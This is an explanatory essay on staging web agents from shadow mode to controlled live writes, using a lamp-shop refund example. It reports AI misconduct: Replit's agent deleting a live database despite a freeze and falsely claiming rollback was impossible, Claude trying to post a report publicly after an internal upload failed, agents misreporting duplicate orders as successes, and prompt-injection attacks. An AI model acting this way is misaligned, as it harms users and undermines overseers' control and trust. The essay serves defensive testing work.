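Suppose the lamp shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. An employee reads the message, checks the order and refunds $40. The agent checks the same message and order and proposes its own refund. The program immediately stores this proposal, along with the pages the agent saw and the model version. Later, the shop compares the proposal with the employee's refund.

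The agent should see the case as the employee first saw it. If it opens the order an hour later, the page already shows "Refunded", which reveals the employee's decision. The shop can run the agent as soon as the request arrives, or save the pages for it. The employee shouldn't see the agent's proposal either, because people tend to go along with suggestions, which would inflate the measured agreement between employee and agent.

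A safer way to hold back the refund is to sign the agent in with a view-only account and give it a separate command that only writes proposed refunds to a file. The agent could instead click the real button and have a filter stop the request, but if the filter misses a request, the customer gets paid twice.

Shadow mode suits companies whose staff already do the work. It is awkward for a personal shopping agent, since the user would still have to do every errand by hand.

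### Where the method comes from

Software teams have long tested new systems on live traffic. In traffic mirroring, a program sends a copy of each request to the new version and discards the new version's response. In a dark launch, the new version runs under real load before users can see it. The software company Adaptive says it mirrors customer emails, sending them to both its production system and a shadow system that runs its newest agents.

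GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool for replacing old code, which the company used when it rewrote the code that controls access to projects. Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, returns the old code's answer and records any mismatch. Engineers then investigate the mismatches, which usually come from errors in the new code but sometimes from the old code or the data. A GitHub engineer told InfoQ (2016) that running both versions can double the computation required.

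GitHub uses Scientist only on code that reads data, because new code that writes to the live database would interfere with the old code's work. But the developer of a web agent most wants to test its writes.

In medicine, the same method is called a silent trial. A model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the predictions. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance) fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live patients. Carmakers have also run driving software this way, in the background while a person drives, and logged where the two differ.

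Shadow mode can also catch faults that a sandbox misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents (AI systems that control robots). It found 60% of the detected faults in a sandbox and the other 40% only in shadow mode. One kind, unstable retries, never appeared in the sandbox because it depended on live timing.

### GitHub's rollout ladder

GitHub now has a similar procedure for agents. Its Agentic Workflows, released as a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), use coding agents for jobs such as sorting bug reports and updating documentation. GitHub recommends giving a workflow more autonomy in four steps, but its names for the steps are confusing.

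| GitHub's step | What happens to the agent's writes | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | The agent only reports what it found | Read-only mode |
| Staged | A program skips each write and shows a preview | Shadow mode |
| Shadow evaluation | The writes go to a disposable stand-in | Sandbox |
| Direct writes | The writes go to the live project | Controlled writes |

Someone who mistakes "shadow evaluation" for shadow mode might let an agent write when they only meant to watch it. The term "staged" is also misleading, because it has little to do with a staging environment. A preview is only part of shadow mode, since the team still has to compare it with what a person did.

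Of the two middle steps, GitHub recommends staged mode when the main doubt is about the agent's judgment, and shadow evaluation when the team also needs to test the agent's writes, for instance whether two simultaneous runs create duplicates. At the lamp shop, staged mode would show whether the agent chooses the right customers to refund, but the shop would need a shadow evaluation to find out whether the refund form accepts what the agent types.

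Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the agent sends each proposed write to a gateway, which records it in a file. A separate program with write permission later reads the file, checks each entry and carries it out. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, staged mode shows the team a preview with every field filled in, such as the title, text and labels of a new bug report. A team can also stage only the riskiest type of write, for example previewing code changes while letting comments through.

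GitHub has two rules about evidence that any developer could adopt. The first is to store the agent's prediction when it makes the decision, instead of reconstructing it from logs later. Logs may not show exactly what the agent would have written, and a person who already knows the right answer may read an ambiguous log too generously.

The other rule is to record whether a person or a program made each correction, whether it was manual or automatic, and how much the team trusts the source. Suppose an employee refunds $40 and the record later changes to $35. A manager may have corrected a mistake, or a script may have deducted postage from every refund that night. If another agent made the change, the shop would be grading the shadow agent against that agent's decision while treating it as a person's.

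### What happens after a write that never went through

Suppose the agent proposes the $40 refund and the program holds it back. On the live site, the payment system might have reported that the customer's card had expired, and the agent would have had to offer another way to pay. In shadow mode, the agent never gets that response. This matters little if the refund is the last step. But if the agent also has to order a replacement lamp and email the customer, the developer sees only the proposed refund and none of the steps that depend on it.

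One remedy is to continue from the employee's work. After the agent proposes the refund, the program waits for the employee to issue the real one, then shows the agent the resulting page and prompts it for the next action. The pages are real, but the agent never has to deal with its own mistakes, which is also true of step-by-step scoring on recorded pages. If the agent proposed refusing the refund, a page confirming the refund doesn't follow from its action.

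In shadow mode, the employee also does much of the searching. *AgentClinic*, a medical benchmark, turned exam questions into consultations in which the model had to gather the facts itself. Models' diagnostic accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of what it was on the written questions. Those models are old, but an agent that makes good choices on pages an employee found may still be bad at finding those pages itself.

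Another remedy is to fake the response. The program sends the agent a refund confirmation with a made-up reference number. GitHub does a limited version of this with temporary IDs, which let an agent refer to a bug report that doesn't exist yet. Faking works well when later steps need only a name for the new item, but badly when the real response would have contained new information, such as that the card had expired. The fake can also contradict the live site. If the agent reloads the order, it will see no refund and may try to issue it again.

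The developer can also copy the case into a sandbox at the first write and let the agent continue there, so that a second write can build on the first. Adaptive's shadow system has its own database, which the company refreshes from a copy every night. A sandbox is probably the best choice for a shop testing an agent on its own website, though it won't reproduce the customer's bank. A developer without one should treat everything after the first blocked write as untested.

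None of these remedies shows how the customer would have reacted. If the agent would have refused a refund that the employee granted, nobody can observe whether the customer would have complained or given up.

Predictions are easier to check because the model's prediction doesn't affect whether the event happens. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while the existing process continued to distribute rental assistance. Within a year, 22 of them had used homelessness services. The list overlapped little with the people the existing process was helping, so the model would have scored poorly on a test of agreement with that process. The shop can check some of its agent's judgments in the same way, for example by waiting to see whether a missing parcel turns up within a week, as the agent predicted.

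### A worked example with 1,000 refund requests

The shop has to define a match before comparing decisions. Agreeing to pay a refund isn't enough if the agent picks the wrong order or amount. The agent's steps can matter too. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives its refund agent eight rules, including verifying the customer's identity and confirming eligibility before moving money. An agent that skips both checks may still propose the right refund, and comparing only final decisions would count that as a match.

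For simplicity, suppose every refund is for the full price and the agent always follows the required steps, so only the decision can differ. The shop runs the agent in shadow mode on 1,000 requests:

| | Employee approves | Employee refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 780 | 50 | 830 |
| Agent refuses | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 930 requests, so the raw agreement is 93%. A program that approved every request would still score 80%. The agent matches 97.5% of the employees' approvals (780 of 800) but only 75% of their refusals (150 of 200).

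*ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses two measures that allow for lopsided data like these. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages, here 86%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, e:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

If the agent approved 83% of requests at random and the employees 80%, they would agree on a fraction e = 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.698 of requests. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.77. The program that approves everything gets a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of zero.

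These measures still take the employees' decisions as the standard. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, addressed the same problem in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, because a new test often has to be compared with an older, imperfect one. It notes that two tests can agree and both be wrong. It discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone and recommends reporting the full table.

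So the shop asks a senior employee to review the 70 disagreements without knowing which decision came from the agent. The agent should have refused 30 of the 50 requests that only it approved, and should have approved 10 of the 20 that only it refused. The agent was therefore wrong in 40 of the disagreements and the employees in 30.

An error rate of 4% for the agent is correct only if all 930 shared decisions were right, which nobody has checked. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by reviewing disagreements alone, and advises checking at least some of the cases of agreement.

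The senior employee then reviews a random 200 of the 930 and finds 10 in which both were wrong. At that rate, the 930 would include about 47 shared errors. The agent's error rate is then (40 + 47) / 1,000, or 8.7%, more than twice the first estimate. The employees' rate is 7.7%. Because only 200 were sampled, the agent's true rate on these requests could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 12%.

The shop should also break the results down by type of request, as *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends for systems that assign work to agents. Agreement of 97% on 900 broken-lamp requests and 57% on 100 lost-parcel requests also averages 93%. That agent might be ready to handle broken lamps, but it shouldn't be deciding lost-parcel requests.

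### Why agents and people disagree, or agree too easily

A disagreement may mean that the agent is wrong, that the employee is wrong, or that the shop has never settled its policy. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that language models were almost always far stricter than people about exceptions, such as accepting the return of a shirt no longer in its original condition. Newer models may be more flexible. Either way, if staff routinely make exceptions to a written rule, a manager has to decide whether the agent should too, because no measure of agreement can determine that.

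When an agent and a human disagree, the agent's answer is sometimes better. An AI system at a Cedars-Sinai urgent care clinic matched the physicians' final decisions in only 56.8% of 461 visits. Where they differed, according to UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher 64% of the time. The physicians did better when symptoms changed or a patient needed a physical examination. This wasn't a true shadow trial, because the physicians could look at the AI's advice, but it shows that treating the 56.8% agreement rate as an accuracy score would be very misleading.

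An agent can also agree with staff because it copies their past decisions. Many companies let an agent look up similar cases and how staff decided them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund request from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, the model approved the refund in three of six attempts. With three past cases labelled as refusals, it approved none. When the same three cases were labelled as approvals, it approved all six. This was only one request, but with past cases every decision matched the labels. An agent that follows the labels will match staff well in shadow mode and repeat their mistakes.

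### Results from published trials

Companies have published few such trials of AI agents, and those below mostly tested single decisions rather than long tasks on websites. Even in medicine, where silent trials are common, their methods and names vary and there is no formal guidance, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review.

The closest agreement between a system and a human on a difficult task comes from Amazon, where a second reviewer can overturn a first reviewer's rejection of a seller's appeal against an enforcement decision. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, built a system on Claude Sonnet 4 that predicts the second reviewer's decision, and ran it on live appeals from 17 January 2026. It matched the second reviewer in 132 of 136 cases, or 97.1% (the paper's abstract gives 96.3%), and never approved an appeal that the second reviewer rejected.

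Du and colleagues attribute the misses to internal tools that only the reviewers had, such as physical checks of warehouse stock, and credit the system with asking for more information instead of guessing. Their figures for each type of decision support this for three of the four misses. In the fourth, the system rejected a seller whom the reviewer reinstated. Du and colleagues don't call the trial shadow mode. They also don't describe hiding the system's answers from the reviewers, so some of the agreement may reflect the system's influence.

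A trial at the courier SF Express produced a less flattering comparison. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to help turn auditors' habits into rules for deciding who is liable for damaged parcels. The company used the resulting program for 22 days while auditors continued to review every case. Across three sets totalling 3,349 cases, the program's accuracy was 77% to 80%, but approving every claim would have scored 75% to 77%. On the largest set, the program's lead was only 0.7 percentage points, although it did catch some of the claims that auditors rejected, which blanket approval would have missed. The auditors could also see the program's answers, so this wasn't a blind comparison either.

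Safety monitors are easier to run in shadow mode, because a monitor gives a verdict on each action and doesn't need a reply from the site. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports that a monitor called Nous checked 30,204 calls over more than 11 days and agreed with the existing rule-based system on 99.47% of them. Dangerous calls were rare, so the agreement rate is much less informative than the 161 disagreements. Nous flagged 157 calls that the existing system had passed, and wrongly blocked four. The developer of Nous, who already knew its verdicts, reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged every call in the sample to be a real danger. Nous then replaced the existing system as the main monitor. The paper acknowledges the risk of bias, but a blind review by someone else would have been a better basis for that decision.

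A trial with no alarms is also hard to interpret. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which checks for fabricated content, raised a false alarm on its first live run because about ten sources used the same star-rating field. Its developers fixed the rule that day, which spared users a daily false alarm, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. But there may have been no fabricated content during those 26 days, so the trial doesn't show that the monitor would detect it.

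The same problem affects any agent that has to handle rare events. Brex's *How we test our agents* objects that shadow mode reveals only the kinds of failure a company has already encountered. Brex built a simulated company with invented fraudsters to test its agent that audits employees' expenses. The objection goes a little too far, since the kidney model's collapse on live patients surprised its developers. But if one refund request in 5,000 is a clever fraud, a shadow trial of 1,000 requests has about an 18% chance of including at least one. The shop would have to test its agent on invented frauds in a sandbox to learn whether it pays them.

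## Controlled writes on live websites

Under controlled writes, the agent's actions take effect on the live site, so clicking "Place order" places a real order that somebody pays for. This is the first tier in which developers can see how a live site responds to the agent's writes, and the first in which a person may have to fix the agent's mistakes. Developers therefore run each write through a series of checks and limit the damage from errors the checks miss. The checks work well against errors a program can recognise, such as a price over the limit, but are much weaker when they depend on a person reading a confirmation prompt carefully.

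### One order, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an agent, "Buy another of the same desk lamp, for no more than $50, and send it to my office." When the agent reaches the checkout page, a control program takes over:

1. The agent proposes the order. The program reads the item, price, address and card from the form and stores them in a record that the model can't edit. Without this record, the later steps have only the model's description to rely on.
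2. The program checks the record against its rules, such as the $50 limit and a list of permitted shops. Without these rules, a misread price can go straight through.
3. If the rules require it, a person approves this exact record. The program asks again if the price changes. Without approval, nobody catches an order that satisfies the rules but isn't what the customer wanted, such as the right lamp in the wrong colour.
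4. The program places the order with an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the shop recognise a repeated request. Without one, a retry may buy a second lamp.
5. The program opens the order history and compares the new order with the record. Without this step, the agent may report an order that the shop never stored.
6. The program completes its log of the record, the approval and the shop's response. Without a log, nobody can trace a stray parcel back to the agent or find other customers affected by the same fault.
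7. If the order is wrong, the program or a person cancels it. Without a plan for this, the lamp may ship while the developer is still looking for the cancel button.

The log should start at step 1, because the program might crash just after placing the order. It should also include the pages the agent saw, because a dispute may depend on what the shop's page showed at the time. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a 2026 benchmark of merchants' websites, points out that payment protocols for agents record what the customer authorised but not the decision behind the purchase.

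Step 2 is difficult when a write breaks a rule but the page doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. When the agent asks to send that file, the recipient and file name look fine.

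Their monitor catches such cases by tracking which data went into each file. Without the monitor, an agent built on a small Llama model carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs with malicious content. When the monitor could block actions, the number fell to 6, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. In these runs, the monitor had a full record of the agent's actions. When parts of it were missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

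### Why an agent may order twice

If an agent orders a lamp and the connection drops before the shop replies, the agent can't tell whether the order went through. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that the request may have failed to arrive, stopped midway, or succeeded with only the reply lost. Retrying may therefore buy the customer a second lamp, while giving up may leave them without one.

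An idempotency key lets the program retry safely, because the site returns the saved result of the first request instead of placing a new order. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works at a large payment company, where reusing a key with different details, such as a new amount, produces an error. Keys can expire after 24 hours, so a retry the next day may count as a new payment.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of idempotency keys in 25,930 runs on simulated services. When the first request had finished and only the reply was lost, the strongest models could usually see this by checking before they retried, and they duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the retry created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li proved that checking alone can't prevent this unless the agent knows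 the longest time a request can take, because until that time has passed, a slow request looks the same as a lost one.

Making every service accept keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry, so the control program should create and attach the keys itself. The agents often missed the duplicates, reporting success in 90% of the runs where they had created one.

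A web agent often can't attach a key, because it clicks the shop's own button and the shop's page decides what to send. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a standard way to send keys in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, which was still a draft in October, and warn that a program can't assume an unfamiliar site will honor one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking before each retry on sites without keys and accepts a small remaining risk of duplicates, though Li's results suggest the risk isn't always small.

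It is safer for the program to mark the order as "attempted" before it clicks, then block a second click until someone knows whether the order went through. An empty order history a minute later doesn't prove that the order failed. For a $40 lamp, the program can wait a day or ask the customer.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Any of these checks can fail, so developers also limit the damage a failure can cause. As in read-only mode, a program outside the model should enforce the limits.

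The least harmful live writes use a test account. For example, the agent might buy a lamp with the developer's card and send it to the developer's office, so a mistake costs the developer money and involves no customers. The shop still has to pack a real lamp, and a hundred such orders would need the shop's consent. Some writes, such as a tip to the police, have no harmless version.

A list of permitted sites and actions should be specific, because "place orders at these three shops" is much safer than "go shopping". The developer also has to know what each permitted action does. Dubey (2026), in *AI Agents on Client Sites*, describes an accident on 29 November at the web company Wbcom Designs. A publishing agent used a tool that, by default, deleted the old featured images on ten blog posts, although the posts still used them as banners. Somebody who approved a plan to "replace the featured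 image" would have approved the deletion without knowing it. Dubey recommends tools that preview their changes and never delete by default.

Spending caps should cover both single orders and totals. With a cap of $50 per order and no daily total, an agent stuck in a loop could place 100 orders and spend $5,000. A prepaid card holding $100 limits the loss to that amount even if the control program fails. Messages cost nothing to send, so they need a cap on how many the agent can send, perhaps 20 a day.

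The developer can also have the agent stop before the final step. The agent fills the basket or drafts the email, and the customer places the order or sends the message. This still saves most of the work, and the customer sees the real page instead of a summary. It works less well for an agent that runs overnight, because someone has to be there to finish each task.

Finally, a stop switch should prevent the control program from sending anything more, since telling the model to stop isn't enough. The switch should also clear any queued writes and sign the agent out of its accounts. It can't recall a request already on its way, so someone has to check the sites afterwards for orders that went through after the stop.

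Some stops should be automatic. Anthropic's coding agent hands control to a person after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and the session ends if no person is available. This helps contain a persistent agent. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the attempt to publish.

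### Compensating actions and the saga pattern

Database engineers worked out a method for tasks that fail halfway long before web agents existed. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each step a compensating action that cancels its effect. If every step succeeds, the task is done. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

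T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent at the lamp shop has to order a replacement lamp, refund the postage and email the customer. If the refund fails, the program cancels the replacement. The email should go last, because nobody can unsend it. arc42, a reference site on software quality, lists putting an irreversible step too early among the ways the pattern fails. A compensating action, such as cancelling the replacement, can also fail or run too soon, as when a slow charge goes through after its refund.

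Garcia-Molina and Salem say that compensation undoes a step only "from a semantic point of view". In their airline example, cancelling a booking subtracts one from the number of reservations rather than restoring the old number, because other people may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. They also note that a missile launch may have no compensating action, and that the best remedy for a letter already sent is a second letter explaining the problem.

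Most of a web agent's writes leave something behind:

| Write | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order a lamp | Cancel before the shop ships it | Little, unless another customer missed the last lamp |
| Charge a card twice | Refund one charge | Days without the money, and perhaps an overdraft fee |
| Email customers the wrong price | Send a correction and an apology | Some customers have already acted on the first email |
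| Pay a non-refundable deposit | None | The whole loss |

Li's scoring counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged twice. Developers should also count corrected mistakes when they measure an agent's error rate. Otherwise, an agent that makes many mistakes and corrects them all will look reliable.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) similarly argues that the system should let the user decide before it takes an irreversible step. Developers will probably have to build much of this themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found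 a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Replit's deleted database

Restoring a backup comes much closer to a true undo, but only the owner of the data can do it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval, but the freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands.

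If the agent had used a separate test database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that deleting live data from the development environment "should never be possible", and the company began separating the two databases that weekend.

Replit already had a working rollback, but the agent told Lemkin that it wouldn't work in this case. Lemkin later recovered the data, but the false claim delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*. A tested restore procedure, written down where a person could find it, would have saved that time. Operators should have one so that they don't have to rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them whether it can be repaired.

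Replit now prevents its agent from modifying live databases directly and lets it read them through a read-only copy. But if the agent deletes a column from the test database, publishing the app deletes it from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on whether the user reads the warning.

Restoring has limits too. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the Core plan offers seven days of history for live databases. That would have been enough for Lemkin, who noticed the deletion quickly, but not for an error like the false homicide tip, which took 72 days to discover. A restore can also erase valid changes that customers made after the chosen restore point.

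### Chrome's safeguards

Google's Chrome browser combines several of these controls for an agent that works on other people's websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides, for each task, which sites are read-only and which are read-writable, meaning the agent may also click and type on them. For a lamp purchase, the shop would be read-writable, a site with lamp reviews would be read-only, and the customer's email would be neither. A malicious review could then not get the agent to search the customer's inbox. Google's first version tracked only the read-writable sites.

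A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker can't influence it directly through the page. If it rejects an action, the main model must make a new plan and may return control to the user after repeated failures.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. The user can watch a log of the agent's steps and stop the agent at any time. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) adds that Chrome's browsing history marks background pages the agent visited, which should help users later tell their own actions from the agent's.

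The sets of sites offer little protection against a malicious review on the lamp shop's own page, because the agent needs to click there. The critic or the user has to catch that attack, and the critic might miss it because it can't read the page and so may lack the facts that show an order is wrong.

Google says it continuously measures how many attacks succeed, but neither account gives a figure. The closest published results come from Trajectory Labs, which tested other companies' agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios, including browser tasks. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with an automatic review of its actions. For Anthropic's latest models, the rate fell from 0.09% to zero with the review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were developed against one of its older models, so the comparison between companies deserves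 some caution.

### Do people check what they approve?

Many of these controls end by asking a person for approval. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in the company's August test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, compared with 89% for the company's classifier.

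The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study probably understates how carefully people check their own purchases. The testers had no real project at risk, and a computer command is harder to understand than "Pay $400". Anthropic was also arguing for its classifier as the default. But reports from real users also suggest that people don't always check agents' actions carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts.

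Agents may ask for approval too often, and people might pay more attention if only consequential writes needed it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although some may simply have wanted a different plan. A web agent could ask only about actions rated HIGH on WebGuard's scale.

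Fewer approval prompts would help, but not enough, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A classifier that picks out the consequential writes will also miss some of them.

The content of the prompt may matter more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. People who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect, and approved 24.2%. A third group saw the same facts in a chronological log and approved 32.5%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing people the facts rather than from how they are arranged.

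The best prompt also led people to reject 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%, and it raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. The delay matters little to a customer buying one lamp, but reviewing 500 orders a day at that pace would take more than four and a half hours.

The facts must also come from a source other than the agent, because an attacker may get it to describe one action while the browser prepares another. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that reads the recipient and amount from the form itself, displays them on a card outside the web page, and checks them again just before sending. Without the card, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, none succeeded, and agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. But a program simulated the user, so the experiment couldn't test whether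 people would read the card.

In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. Checking at chosen points along the way took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it. The paper's method chooses the points that save the most time, which makes sense when the user can redo a faulty step. An irreversible write needs a check beforehand, even if that slows the task.

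Developers can test whether their approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse. If approvers pass most of the planted errors, the agent is in practice working without approval, and the developer should lower its caps to match. A long run of approvals isn't a good reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

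### How much harm to expect before anyone notices

Some harmful writes will get past every check. A simple formula estimates how many:

expected harmful writes = tasks per day × share released × harm rate × days until detection

The share released is the fraction of tasks in which the agent may write to live sites. The harm rate is the average number of harmful writes that get past all the checks per released task. The days until detection include the time it takes to stop the problem as well as notice it.

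Suppose a company handles 50,000 tasks a day and releases 1% of them, and 0.2% of the released tasks cause a harmful write. That is 500 released tasks and an average of one harmful write per day. The company can expect 3 harmful writes if it notices the problem after three days, and 72 if it takes 72 days, which is how long Anthropic took to discover the false homicide tip.

If the company adds human approval and approvers catch 13.6% of the harmful writes, as in Anthropic's test, the 72 falls to about 62. If they catch 76%, as with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, it falls to about 17. In this example, finding the problem within three days lowers the number more than approval does at either rate. But faster detection doesn't protect the first person harmed, so approval is still worthwhile for writes where even one mistake would be serious.

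The formula assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, but an agent's errors often don't. If a shop rearranges its address form overnight, the agent could fill it in wrongly in all 500 of the next day's tasks. A cap of 50 address changes a day would limit the harm to 50 wrong addresses. Developers should calculate this worst case as well as the average. They should also count severe harms separately, because the formula gives equal weight to a misdirected lamp and a false police tip.

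A program can shorten the delay by comparing each day's log with the records on the sites. This comparison would reveal a wrong house number the same day, instead of when a customer complains about a missing parcel. It wouldn't have revealed the false tip, because the police website received exactly what the model had proposed to send. A person has to read a sample of the writes to catch such errors.

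## Why results on one tier may not hold on the next

A developer who promotes an agent to the next tier assumes it will behave much as it did on the last one. If the agent saves the right address in 95 of 100 sandbox runs, the developer expects a success rate of about 95% at the real shop. The result may be worse because the real shop differs from the copy, because strangers can write on the real shop's pages, because practice in the sandbox left the agent with bad habits, or because the agent behaved differently in the sandbox when it took it for a test. The most detailed recent evidence concerns the last of these causes. It comes from hacking exercises, so its rates are a poor guide to shopping tasks, though the explanations may still apply.

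### Scores on copied and live sites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, the set of 300 tasks on live sites. At the time, some developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older live test. People judged six agents' attempts at the Online-Mind2Web tasks. OpenAI's Operator completed 61%, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%. One of those four was SeeAct, which was already more than a year old.

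All six are now obsolete, but their results still show that rankings can change from one benchmark to another. Browser Use, an open-source agent, had reported 89% on WebVoyager, slightly ahead of Operator's 87%. On Online-Mind2Web it completed 30% of tasks, about half of Operator's share. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so leaving a sandbox can't explain the drop. WebVoyager's tasks were too easy, since a basic agent that relied on Google searches could complete 51%.

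Comparing published sandbox scores with live ones is just as treacherous:

| Agent's model | Sandbox score | Live score on Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 58% on WebArena (812 tasks) | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% on REAL (112 tasks) | 56% |

The agents' higher scores outside the sandbox in the table may not be due to the change of tier. The tasks, the scoring and the programs around the models also differed, and any of these can affect scores more than the tier does.

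More recent evidence is indirect but allows a rough estimate of live performance. In the BreakingWeb tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from about 72% to 44.5% when something on the site went wrong. If a third of live errands run into such a problem, its success rate would be about 63%. If one live site in five also blocks the agent outright, the rate would fall to about 50%. Both shares are guesses, and a developer can replace them with figures from read-only mode.

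### Attacks that the sandbox doesn't contain

Testing an agent in a sandbox without prompt injection gives no information about how it responds to such attacks. Suppose an agent obeys any instruction it finds in a product review. In a sandbox where the developer wrote all the reviews and none are malicious, it may complete every task without doing any harm. On a live shopping site, the same agent could follow instructions in a review written by a thief and send the thief a customer's order.

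Adding a fixed set of attacks to the tests helps, but the agent's score will still tend to overstate how safe it is on live sites. The developer may have trained the agent on those attacks or adjusted a filter until it caught them. Attackers on live sites can also change their text when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

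Both results can be true of the same agent. If each new wording of an attack has a 0.5% chance of working, a test with 100 stored attacks has about a 61% chance of finding no weakness (0.995¹⁰⁰). But an attacker who tries 500 wordings has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then post it on every page that accepts comments.

Trajectory Labs reported near-zero attack success rates for Anthropic's latest models, but the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so the rates may not hold for attacks written against the newer ones. Developers should have people write new attacks against the current version, let them keep trying, and record how many attempts they need. They should repeat the test after each model update, since an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

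### Habits from places where everything resets

Suppose a sandboxed shop is slow to respond, and an agent in training clicks "Place order" again. If the scoring program checks only that a lamp is on its way, the agent isn't penalized for the second click. The reset then removes the extra lamp, whereas a customer on a live site would have to pay for both.

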